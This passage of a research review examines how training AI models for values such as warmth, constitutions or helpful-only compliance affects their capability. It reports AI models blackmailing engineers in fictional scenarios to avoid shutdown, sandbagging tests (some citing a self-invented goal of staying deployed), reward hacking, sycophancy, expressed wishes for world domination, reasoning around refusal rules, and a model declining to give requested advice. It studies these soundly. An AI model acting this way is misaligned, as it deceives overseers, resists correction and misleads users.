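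It's also possible that the alignment and capability tests partly measure the same thing. Across 13 earlier OpenAI models, the team found an average correlation of only 0.107 between scores on different alignment tests. When they removed the part of each score that a model's general ability could predict, the average fell to 0.063. A model that reads requests more carefully might therefore do better on both honesty and programming tests. The gains in conduct and capability could then reflect the same improvement.

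### Training models to be warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found the opposite effect with a different trait, warmth. The researchers, at the Oxford Internet Institute, define a model's warmth as how far its answers lead people to infer good intentions, friendliness and sociability. They first released the work as a 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

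In one preprint, researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had a language model rewrite the assistant's replies to sound warmer. They told it to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, while preserving all the facts and keeping any additions short. They then fine-tuned five models on the result, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version.

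The questions came from four tests with answers that the researchers could check:

| Test | What it measures | Increase in errors after warmth training (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resisting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

After adjusting for the test and the model, the researchers estimate an average increase of 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worse cases. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, 11 points when it included a wrong answer that the user believed, and only 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

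Fine-tuning itself can't easily explain the errors. The team also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and neutral "cold" style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. This is close to the control needed to separate the effect of a trait from that of any further training, and unlike OpenAI's control, it includes accuracy scores. The researchers point out that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

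Prompting a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, also produced errors. The effect was smaller and less consistent, though one model lost up to 14 points when users stated wrong beliefs.

Standard capability tests missed nearly all of this loss of reliability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Someone who measured the alignment tax with these benchmarks would have reported zero for four of the five models, even though those models had become less reliable when an unhappy person asked a medical question.

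This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's capability table, which also uses examinations and programming tasks. But a hidden loss of the same kind is unlikely there, because Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the trait model was more factually accurate than the baseline in health conversations. It also did better on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI's training targeted truthfulness, among other traits, and rewarded the model for making the strongest claim the evidence supports, so it worked against the errors that warmth training encouraged. The difference in traits may not fully explain the results, because the studies also used different methods. OpenAI mixed a small share of trait data into reinforcement learning, and the rest of the training presumably kept rewarding correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues used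 supervised fine-tuning on warm text alone, with no reward for correct answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues say that their results may overstate the risk in real products, because developers use more elaborate training and people may seldom combine personal disclosures with factual questions. The results may also understate it, because the training conversations were ordinary, not the intimate exchanges that a companion app would use. The researchers suspect that models learn to link warmth with softening the truth partly from human conversation, where people often do this to be kind. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities.

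## Does the cost depend on which values are taught, and how?

The warmth experiment and the one by Jagadeesh and colleagues differed in method and in the values they taught, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Other teams have changed fewer things at a time, teaching values before or after a model becomes an assistant, and through rules with or without reasons.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining

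Internet text contains a lot of discussion of dangerous AI, and a model playing the part of an AI assistant might behave like the AI described in that text. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a final stage of pretraining called midtraining. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

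For one model, the team added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. Other language models wrote them as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. In each, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, picks the aligned option, and explains why it rejected the alternative. A second model got the same amount of text about AIs that choose badly. For a third, the team removed most text about AI (about 9% of the web data) and repeated other documents to replace it.

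The team tested the models' conduct with 4,174 questions, each with an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new model loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI itself. Before post-training, on the questions that the synthetic documents covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with added documents about well-behaved AI 9%. All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

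The team also tried adding the documents later. One model got them only during midtraining. Another got them in an extra billion tokens of training after that, half synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. Capability scores after post-training, in percent, were:

| Test | No added documents | AI text filtered out | Added throughout | Added in midtraining | Added at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
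| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 48 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

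The average loss was between 2 and 4 points, which the paper calls a minimal safety tax. Every model's post-training included about 150,000 safety examples, so this figure measures the additional loss from teaching values in pretraining and excludes any loss from ordinary safety training.

The loss varies by benchmark. The model trained with the documents throughout lost 11 points each on ARC Easy and PIQA, which account for over two thirds of its total loss. The two models that got the documents late in training kept their ARC Easy scores within two points but lost six points on MMLU. The paper describes MMLU as largely unchanged, which seems inconsistent with its own table. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the six-point drop is too large to be chance variation in scoring, though it might come from chance variation in training.

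The team offers some reasons not to blame the values. Other researchers had selected the web text by how well models trained on it did on MMLU, ARC Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so adding almost anything else might lower those scores. The model with documents throughout fits this explanation well, losing 29 points in total across those four tests and only 3 across the others. Its training text also came in a different order, and the team couldn't afford to repeat any run to see how much scores vary by chance. The filtered model's results hint at that variation, since it lost 5 points on CUTE, a test of the characters in words, which has no obvious connection with text about AI.

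If the selected web text explains the capability loss, adding any synthetic documents would cause it, whatever values they taught. Results for the model trained on stories of badly behaved AI could have tested this, since that model had just as many added documents with the opposite content, but the capability table leaves it out.

The loss of capability seems to depend on when a model is given the synthetic documents. A model given them only at the end of pretraining saw about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as one given them throughout, and lost about half as much capability on average. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other model. These are single runs, but the result is convenient for developers, who could add such a stage to a model they have already pretrained.

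### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, a second trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third trained on neither set. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering, with no safety training.

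The three models did not differ significantly on GPQA Diamond or on a set of Codeforces programming problems, so the comparison found no loss from either kind of document. It includes the control that the smaller experiment's capability table lacks. The post doesn't report the scores, so readers can't tell how small a difference the comparison could have detected. Later training could also explain the lack of a loss, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would probably repair some damage to those skills. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had no such stage.

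The later training also seems to have removed most of the benefit. On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier experiment, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but by smaller margins. On more realistic tests of conversation and of agents using tools, there was no consistent difference between the models that had read about good AIs and those that had read about bad ones. On one conversation test, the model that had read about bad AIs behaved better. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good conduct faster afterwards. A method that changes behavior so little would probably have little effect on capabilities, so this is weak evidence that models can be taught deeply held values without becoming less capable.

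Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give another reason to suspect that values taught this way are shallow. They invented a job in which a model dispatches trading ships. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the motives lead to different choices.

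After training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the experiment, followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter reduced this to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps when later training fully specifies the behavior a developer wants, but can't make up for later training that teaches the wrong behavior. If a developer has to reinforce the values during post-training to keep them, the capability lost in midtraining alone underestimates the total loss, and the losses from safety fine-tuning also matter.

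### Helpfulness training can wear down values

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) reversed the usual question and asked how much of a value survives when a developer trains the model to be useful.

They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 general instructions and answers from Dolly and another on 5,000 programming examples from Magicoder, keeping all other settings the same. A language model graded both copies on two tests of moral reasoning. ANIMA covers the treatment of animals, and MORU covers a wider range of morally uncertain situations, including ones about unfamiliar kinds of beings.

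| Training after the compassion documents | ANIMA, English | MORU, English | MORU, English, Malay and Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% | 58.0% | – |
| Helpfulness (Dolly) | 35.7% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| Programming (Magicoder) | 65.2% | 71.9% | 51.2% |

Helpfulness training lowered the compassion score by about 25 points. Programming training raised it by five points, but the rise was not statistically significant. The pattern also held in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data were in English. On the non-English ANIMA questions, the programming model scored 48.6% and the helpfulness model scored 22.9%.

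On MORU, the programming model's advantage disappeared when Malay and Hindi questions were included. Seawell and colleagues attribute this largely to the language of the models' answers. The programming model answered Hindi questions in Hindi 60% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness model, and both models scored lower when they answered in Hindi.

They favor overlap as the explanation, which would also explain why code edits conflicted less with earlier training than general instructions did in Chen, Shen and colleagues' experiments. Helpfulness data consist of conversations, and models also show compassion in conversations, so training for either helpfulness or compassion changes the other.

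The effect is large, but the evidence for it is limited. ANIMA's English part has only 30 questions. There is also no comparison model trained without the compassion documents, so we can't tell whether the model lost the compassion it had learned or got worse at answering moral questions in general. The drop on MORU suggests the second explanation. So does the use of Dolly, whose human-written answers are often short, because a short answer is less likely to raise the considerations a grader is looking for.

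Compassion fell much further with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. On all 114 ANIMA questions, the helpfulness model scored 15.4% and the programming model 30.3%. The model with no further training would score about 44%, if we combine its results in English and in other languages. Programming data therefore did less damage than helpfulness data here, but did not preserve compassion. The two runs also used different reward models, which may explain part of the gap between them. The result fits OpenAI's, where reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering eroded most of what the documents had taught.

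The paper says that programming data preserve values without measurably reducing general reasoning, but the only reasoning it measured was moral reasoning, on MORU. None of its tests measure mathematics or programming, so it can't show whether teaching compassion makes a model less capable. It does show a conflict between training for helpfulness and training for compassion. A developer who wants both in the finished model has to teach compassion again after the helpfulness training, or mix the two kinds of training.

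### Three constitutions with the same rules

The experiments so far vary when a developer teaches a value. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, varied the reasons that come with it. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, character training on three constitutions. (Researchers have also used character training to limit the side effects of removing a model's refusals.)

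All three constitutions contain the same five rules: avoid serious harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses, such as Colby and Monterey Jack, over six others, such as Roquefort and Stilton. The odd rules are included to show whether the training worked, since the original model already follows the ordinary ones to some extent but does not prefer American cheeses.

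The constitutions differ in the reasons they give for obeying the rules. One lists the rules without justifying them. Another says the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and are just as binding when the model can't see their purpose. The last derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. It tells the model to avoid harm because other countries will adopt American AI only if they trust it, and to be honest because Americans who rely on the model would otherwise fall behind foreign competitors.

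The training had three stages:

1. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model trained on about 25 million tokens of text that describes an assistant following the constitution. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote these 13,000 to 14,000 documents for each constitution. One explains to a puzzled user that the assistant's taste in cheese is intended and not a bug.
2. In context distillation, the method Askell and colleagues used in 2021, gpt-oss-20b answered questions with the constitution in its instructions and then trained on its own answers without the constitution. Automated judges first removed answers that broke a rule, or whose reasoning relied on OpenAI's built-in policy.
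3. In reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers against the constitution for 60 steps.

By the end of training, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company, which the original model rarely did. They also gave fewer harmful answers to dangerous requests disguised as math problems. They did less reward hacking on short tasks whose prompts reveal a way to trick the grader, but about as much as the original on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. In a test that gives an agent the chance to do something harmful, the models with bare and assigned rules acted harmfully somewhat more often than the original, and the model with the American justification did so about as often.

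The researchers measured capability after each stage with GPQA and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Accuracy on both fell after training on the synthetic documents and returned close to the original model's level after reinforcement learning. The differences between the three constitutions were small, and none was consistently better. On this evidence, the reason behind a rule has little effect on how much capability the model loses, and the final loss is near zero.

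The recovery has at least two possible causes. One is practice on mathematics and code, which may have restored general habits of careful reasoning that the documents had disturbed, even though GPQA and IFBench test other things. From the second stage on, the researchers mixed in mathematics problems and programming tasks from two collections, MATH and KodCode. In the second stage, these made up 60% of the examples and the constitution questions made up 40%. In each step of the third stage, they made up 55% and 28% of the prompts.

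The origin of the text could also explain it. Another model wrote the documents, which resemble pretraining text rather than an assistant's conversations, while the second and third stages used gpt-oss-20b's own answers. In the experiments on safety fine-tuning, training a model on its own words did far less damage than training it on someone else's.

To tell these apart, someone would have to train without the mathematics and code. Like SAVeR², the experiment also lacks a baseline trained only on the mathematics and code with the same amount of compute, so the return to the original level could hide a loss of capability. Khursheed and colleagues trained each constitution once, on a single model, and updated only a small set of added weights, so noise could easily obscure a real difference of a few points between constitutions.

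The wording of the constitutions may also have limited the loss of capability. Under all three, the model should help fully when a request carries no serious risk, and decline only the harmful part of a mixed request. A constitution that only listed things to avoid might have led to more refusals, but the experiment can't show this because all three included these instructions.

### Do reasons make the training more efficient?

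*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found larger benefits from giving reasons, though for a model's conduct. Its method, which was adapted to produce the documents in the three-constitution experiment, trains a model on documents about its rules before post-training. The paper compared a specification of bare rules with one that explained the values behind them. With the explanations, the model was less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it. This result doesn't show whether explanations affect a model's ability in mathematics or programming.

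*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training after some Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on about 10,000 invented scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal unethically but chooses not to. This only reduced misaligned behavior on similar tests from 22% to 15%. They then produced new answers by adding instructions that led the model to discuss its values as it decided. Training on these answers, with the instructions removed, reduced the rate to about 3%.

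The assistant did the right thing in both sets of training data, so the improvement came from the explanations. Repeating some measurements with 8,000 examples in every dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data didn't cause the improvement.

In their most efficient dataset, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and Claude gives a considered answer in line with its constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misalignment to about the level achieved with 85 million tokens of the invented scenarios. The most important step in making the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, misalignment was 19% instead of about 1%.

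Kutasov and colleagues report how their models behaved but not how capable they were, so their work is only indirect evidence about capability. Larger sets of refusals did more damage in Xie and colleagues' experiments, so a dataset 28 times smaller might well do less, unless it changes the model's behavior just as much. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that it found no loss of capability that it considered unacceptable. Outsiders would need a version of the same model trained without these techniques to estimate any loss.

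One example from the advice data shows where a cost could appear. A security architect for a power grid says that automated defenses currently need human approval before they affect more than 10% of network capacity, and asks what the limit should be. In the training answer, Claude declines to recommend a number because it lacks the details of the grid that the choice depends on, and because the choice belongs to the people responsible. It then suggests tiers of automated response, faster approval, and different limits for heat waves.

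A careful consultant might give a similar answer, but a grader looking for a recommended limit would mark it incomplete, much as Yoon and colleagues' AI judge marked down safety-trained models for leaving things out. The transcript shows that training on deference can teach a kind of answer that some tests penalize, but a single transcript doesn't show that the models learned to withhold advice.

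It is also unclear whether reasons are enough without examples. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on example decisions that covered five of the charter's seven rules, then tested them on the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had read documents about the charter, and 19% of the time if it had not. This advantage shrank when the team replaced the documents that showed dispatchers following those two rules with general descriptions of such conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good conduct were not enough without the principles, and that using both together worked best. The two findings are compatible if a model needs the examples to learn what a principle requires.

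Anthropic's results conflict more clearly with those of the three-constitution experiment, in which the reasons made little difference, but the designs differed. In Anthropic's experiment, the reasons appeared in the answers the model learned from. In the three-constitution experiment, the second-stage instructions told the model to consider the relevant parts of its constitution before every answer, so all three versions trained on reasoning about rules, and only the justification for the rules changed. Loyalty to one country is also a strained reason for honesty, and a better reason might have had more effect.

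### Political and partisan values

The constitution built on loyalty to America tests the effect of political content as well as of reasons. The researchers chose it as a test case, not a recommendation, and note that the same method could make a model favor any country. Training gpt-oss-20b with this constitution did not noticeably reduce its accuracy in science or in following instructions.

Those tests can't detect the most likely cost, which is worse advice on questions where the model's preferences matter. The answer to a question about quantum mechanics doesn't depend on which country a model prefers, but its recommendation of a supplier might. Both constitutions with explicit justifications tell the model to describe a cheese's taste accurately but not to treat taste as a reason to prefer it. A model that did this faithfully would give worse advice to a cook who wanted the best cheese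 for a particular dish. It would do the same to a company comparing American and foreign software, with more money at stake. The version with assigned rules also tells the model to say openly when it is siding with America, which at least lets the user discount the recommendation.

Standard benchmarks also missed most of the harm from warmth training. To measure how much teaching a model a partisan value reduces its accuracy, researchers would have to write a set of questions that includes some where the favored side is wrong, and compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the others.

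## What else changes when a model is trained never to refuse?

The simplest way to isolate the cost of harmlessness training would be to compare an assistant with a version of itself that never refuses. That works only if taking away the refusals leaves the rest of the model as it was. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, examined five helpful-only models and found that most of them differed from ordinary assistants in several other ways. (Khursheed and Roger also worked on the experiment with three constitutions.)

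### Five existing models

One of the five was Jinx, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (Zhao and Dong, 2025). Another was a copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its weights edited to suppress refusals. The other three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Little is public about how most of these models were made, so the researchers could not tell what caused the differences between them.

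Jinx had the most serious problems. The researchers asked it eight harmless questions that earlier work had used to detect emergent misalignment. Some of its answers suggested that the user do something dangerous or criminal, and some expressed a wish for world domination. It occasionally referred to instructions to "ignore human laws and values", which nobody had given it. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers think a model could easily pick up this wish from training against refusals, and that the wish would be dangerous in a highly capable model.

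OpenAI had seen a similar effect in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) asked it 44 questions and found that 7% of its answers showed malice or promoted something illegal or unethical. About half of those answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. OpenAI had trained the model to provide this sort of material on request, and the behavior apparently spread to users who hadn't asked for it. Fine-tuning the model on harmless data written by people sometimes made such answers up to three times as common, in the same few areas.

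Some helpful-only models still refuse. The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and that of Opus 4.5 sometimes did. OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini also refuses in some areas. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often gave a harmful answer and then called it inappropriate when the user asked about it. The researchers infer that neither model had learned its new behavior very deeply.

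Four of the five models, all except Sonnet 4.5, supported users who expressed delusions. Training a model not to refuse seems to have also taught it not to disagree. This makes the model less useful and less safe, because someone with a false belief about their health or their code needs to hear that it is false.

The researchers also tested how models respond to distress, using prompts in which the user mentions something like a breakup or a death and then asks an unrelated question. Ordinary assistants almost always offered sympathy and answered the question, while many helpful-only models just answered the question. A system prompt (instructions a business or developer gives a model before the conversation starts) asking for empathy partly brought the sympathy back. A grader who checks only for correct answers would not notice the difference.

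The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a task, much more often than the ordinary version, which could distort capability tests. The researchers found this by repeating an earlier test that gives the model simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and a document implying that a high score would get in the way of that goal. In its reasoning, the ordinary version often identified the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version put the goal ahead of getting the sums right. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their ordinary counterparts or less.

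We could describe this as obedience, since the model was pursuing the goal in its instructions. But a developer who uses a helpful-only model to find out what a system can do might mistake deliberate errors for inability.

Alibaba trains its models not to answer questions on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Of the two Qwen models, the edited Qwen3.5 no longer refused these questions and Jinx refused fewer of them. Both often gave answers that strongly favored the party, especially when the question was in Chinese, a slant that the refusals had partly hidden.

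### When the instructions say to refuse

The most important finding for measuring an alignment tax is that most of the helpful-only models helped with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse such requests. These models could obey other system prompts but disobeyed this one, so they weren't simply doing what they were told. The researchers suggest that such models may "simply have broken refusal mechanisms".

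An ideal instruction-following model would act differently:

| Situation | Ordinary HHH assistant | Ideal instruction-follower | Most of the helpful-only models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request, no instructions about it | Refuses | Helps | Help |
| Harmful request, system prompt says to refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Help |

Suppose a bank's system prompt tells its assistant not to help anyone get around identity checks. An instruction-following assistant would decline such a request even if it had no ethical training. A helpful-only model like most of those in the study would probably explain how to do it, which would be harmful and would also disobey the bank.

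Helpful-only training and instruction-following training have different goals. Developers train a helpful-only model to comply with every request, including a customer's request that its principal has told it to refuse. The argument that an AI can stay competitive by doing only what its principal wants is about instruction-following training. A model that can't refuse when its principal asks it to is therefore a poor test of that argument, whatever its score.

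Ordinary tests of instruction following can miss this fault. IFEval checks instructions that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words. Jinx-32B scored 70.0%, compared with 70.9% for the original Qwen3-32B.

Reminders didn't work well in the gpt-oss-20b experiments either. Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward both the original model and character-trained versions of it for answering harmful requests in one particular disguise, while penalizing them for answering the same requests in plain form. The original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of the disguised requests before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The character-trained models reached only 60% by step 60 but caught up by step 120. Putting the constitution back into their instructions did not bring the rate close to its starting level.

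The character-trained models could still recall the rules. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. If other models do this too, an operator who adds a rule to the system prompt may find that the model just comes up with reasons why the rule does not apply.

### Did the compliance training cause the faults?

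Any fine-tuning can change a model in ways its developer didn't intend, so the faults might have been unrelated to refusals. To check, Khursheed, Sosis and Roger made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained the models to comply with harmful requests and included maths problems to maintain their general ability. The new models had many of the same faults as the existing ones. They gave some misaligned answers, usually more as training went on. They often expressed regret for their harmful answers when asked about them, agreed with users too readily, and kept helping when the system prompt told them to refuse.

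In the control, the researchers replaced the compliance data with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. This is good evidence that the content of the data mattered, at least in supervised fine-tuning, the only stage the control covered.

Two datasets of the same size can still differ in style, however. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and sensible financial advice. The risky advice made the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned, and as few as 40 examples of sensible advice reversed this. The model then stayed aligned even when the team trained it on the risky advice again. But the sensible answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made them about the same length, the second round of risky advice misaligned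 the model again.

So the amount of emergent misalignment can depend on features of the data unrelated to ethics. In the helpful-only study, compliance data from different sources also caused different amounts of misalignment. A helpful-only model won't necessarily be as misaligned as Jinx, or as mildly misaligned as the helpful-only Sonnet 4.

The researchers also trained some pretrained models that had not yet been made into assistants. After training only on conversations about harmless mathematics, the models followed instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. No one had trained them to refuse, so this presumably came from the pretraining text, which may include many examples of assistants refusing. Training pretrained models to comply with harmful requests often caused more misalignment than the same training did in finished assistants.

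This makes it harder to define a model "without harmlessness training". A developer who trains a pretrained model only to follow instructions may still get one that refuses some harmful requests. To get one that never refuses, the developer has to train against that tendency, and this extra training seems to cause the side effects.

### How much character training repaired

The researchers then tried to make better helpful-only models. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only character and trained models on conversations about its principles. They also trained some models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The approach resembles that of *Open Character Training* (2025), which used handwritten constitutions to give three small open models a range of personas.

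These models still complied with nearly all harmful requests, but they gave fewer misaligned answers, rarely disowned what they had said, and were more likely to refuse when the system prompt told them to. The Qwen versions also became less censored. To check whether the misalignment was merely hidden, the researchers made harmful requests before asking about power. The models trained on documents gave slightly more misaligned answers after the harmful requests, but still far fewer than other helpful-only models.

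Some problems remained. The models still often supported users' delusions, although part of the training was meant to stop this. Models trained on the synthetic documents sandbagged on arithmetic more often than either ordinary assistants or the other helpful-only models. They sometimes did so even without an assigned goal, and their reasoning then mentioned one they had made up, such as staying deployed. When asked whether they were HHH or helpful-only, they often said HHH. All the character-trained models behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first.

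The researchers had to write each behavior they wanted into the training, including obeying an instruction to refuse and answering political questions objectively, because these did not follow from a general aim of being helpful. They compare this with HHH training, in which a developer also has to spell out how to balance many considerations.

A well-behaved helpful-only model is therefore a product of character training too. Its developer has chosen a different set of values for it, so it doesn't show what a model is like before anyone adds values. If character training reduces capability, this kind of reference model has lost some as well.

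### What happened to capability

Reinforcement learning that taught gpt-oss-20b to answer disguised harmful requests had little effect on its abilities, though its IFBench score fell slightly. But after this training, both the original and the character-trained models took harmful actions more often in an unrelated agent test. The original model also lied more often on factual questions, while the character-trained models lied barely more than before.

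Jinx models lost more ability. Zhao and Dong made helpful-only versions of several open models and tested them against the originals. The results for six Qwen3 models, in percent, were:

| Model size (parameters) | IFEval, original | IFEval, Jinx | GPQA, original | GPQA, Jinx | LiveMathBench, original | LiveMathBench, Jinx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 235 billion | 74.6 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 71.8 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
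| 32 billion | 70.9 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 62.6 | 87.1 | 80.1 |
| 30 billion | 73.5 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 |
| 14 billion | 73.2 | 69.9 | 60.3 | 59.1 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| 8 billion | 71.1 | 68.6 | 57.6 | 51.5 | 75.0 | 63.3 |
| 4 billion | 70.8 | 65.5 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 74.6 | 61.7 |

The original models refused between 84% and 96% of a set of harmful requests, and the Jinx versions refused at most 1%. The two smallest models lost 12 and 13 points in mathematics. Zhao and Dong call the loss of general ability minor, which is reasonable for the 14-billion-parameter model but not for these two.

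The individual score changes are uncertain, because LiveMathBench has only 64 problems and the researchers ran each one four times. The 32-billion-parameter model's seven-point drop amounts to about four and a half problems. But 16 of the 18 changes in the table are losses, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Overwriting is a likely explanation for these losses, since Zhao and Dong didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of harmless data. The results therefore don't show that refusing makes a model better at mathematics. The losses still matter for the choice of reference model. If we used Jinx-32B as the baseline for Qwen3-32B, the alignment tax in mathematics would be 80.1 − 87.1 = −7.0 points. This apparent gain from safety training may only reflect damage from removing it.

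### Bad advice and a malicious character

In the Jinx models, ability and values changed together. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to change them separately by comparing two ways of training a model to behave badly. They used two ordinary assistant models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and questions about health, careers and car maintenance.

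One set of training answers contained incorrect advice in a normal tone. GPT-5 wrote the other set by answering 6,000 questions from each subject in the voice of an evil assistant that wants to cause suffering. The team tested the fine-tuned models on MMLU and had GPT-4.1-mini score how malicious their answers to other questions were.

The models that learned from bad advice scored lower on MMLU in every group of subjects, but their answers showed almost no malice. The models that learned the evil character gave much more malicious answers, while their MMLU scores hardly changed. The same happened in both model families. Su and colleagues conclude that this kind of misalignment is a change in disposition rather than a loss of knowledge.

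One of their examples suggests why. A user asks whether ankle discomfort after a cold shower could be a sign of poor circulation. The evil assistant says that it could be, or that the cause could be inflammation or nerve trouble, and then recommends ignoring it so that it gets worse. Apart from the cruel recommendation, the answer is roughly correct. If most of the evil answers were like this, the models were still trained on correct medical knowledge as they learned to be malicious. Training on incorrect advice, however, teaches a model to make false statements, so a lower exam score is not surprising.

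Other experiments disagree about how bad advice affects a model's behavior. Su and colleagues took their incorrect answers from Wang and colleagues, who found that such data made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because Rao and colleagues also got misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-14B, using bad financial advice. The experiments also differed in the subject of the advice, the training settings and the definition of misalignment, any of which could matter.

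The MMLU finding is more relevant here, but it covers only one test of knowledge. A model can answer exam questions correctly and still give a patient dangerous advice. Most of the warm models, for example, kept their MMLU scores but made more mistakes with unhappy users. Still, if teaching a model to be malicious doesn't lower its exam scores, teaching it to be kind probably won't raise them. That is a reason to suspect that the trait model in OpenAI's experiment gained on GPQA through habits such as checking its own assumptions, rather than through concern for other people.

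## How much performance is lost because the system declines or is blocked?

Helpful-only models are a poor way to measure how much performance is lost to refusals, because the training that removes refusals also changes much else. Anthropic's June 2026 release allows a cleaner comparison because the company offered the same weights in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mainly organizations that defend important software, while Claude Fable 5 went on general release with extra filters. Any real difference between their scores therefore comes from the filters.

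### How the filters work

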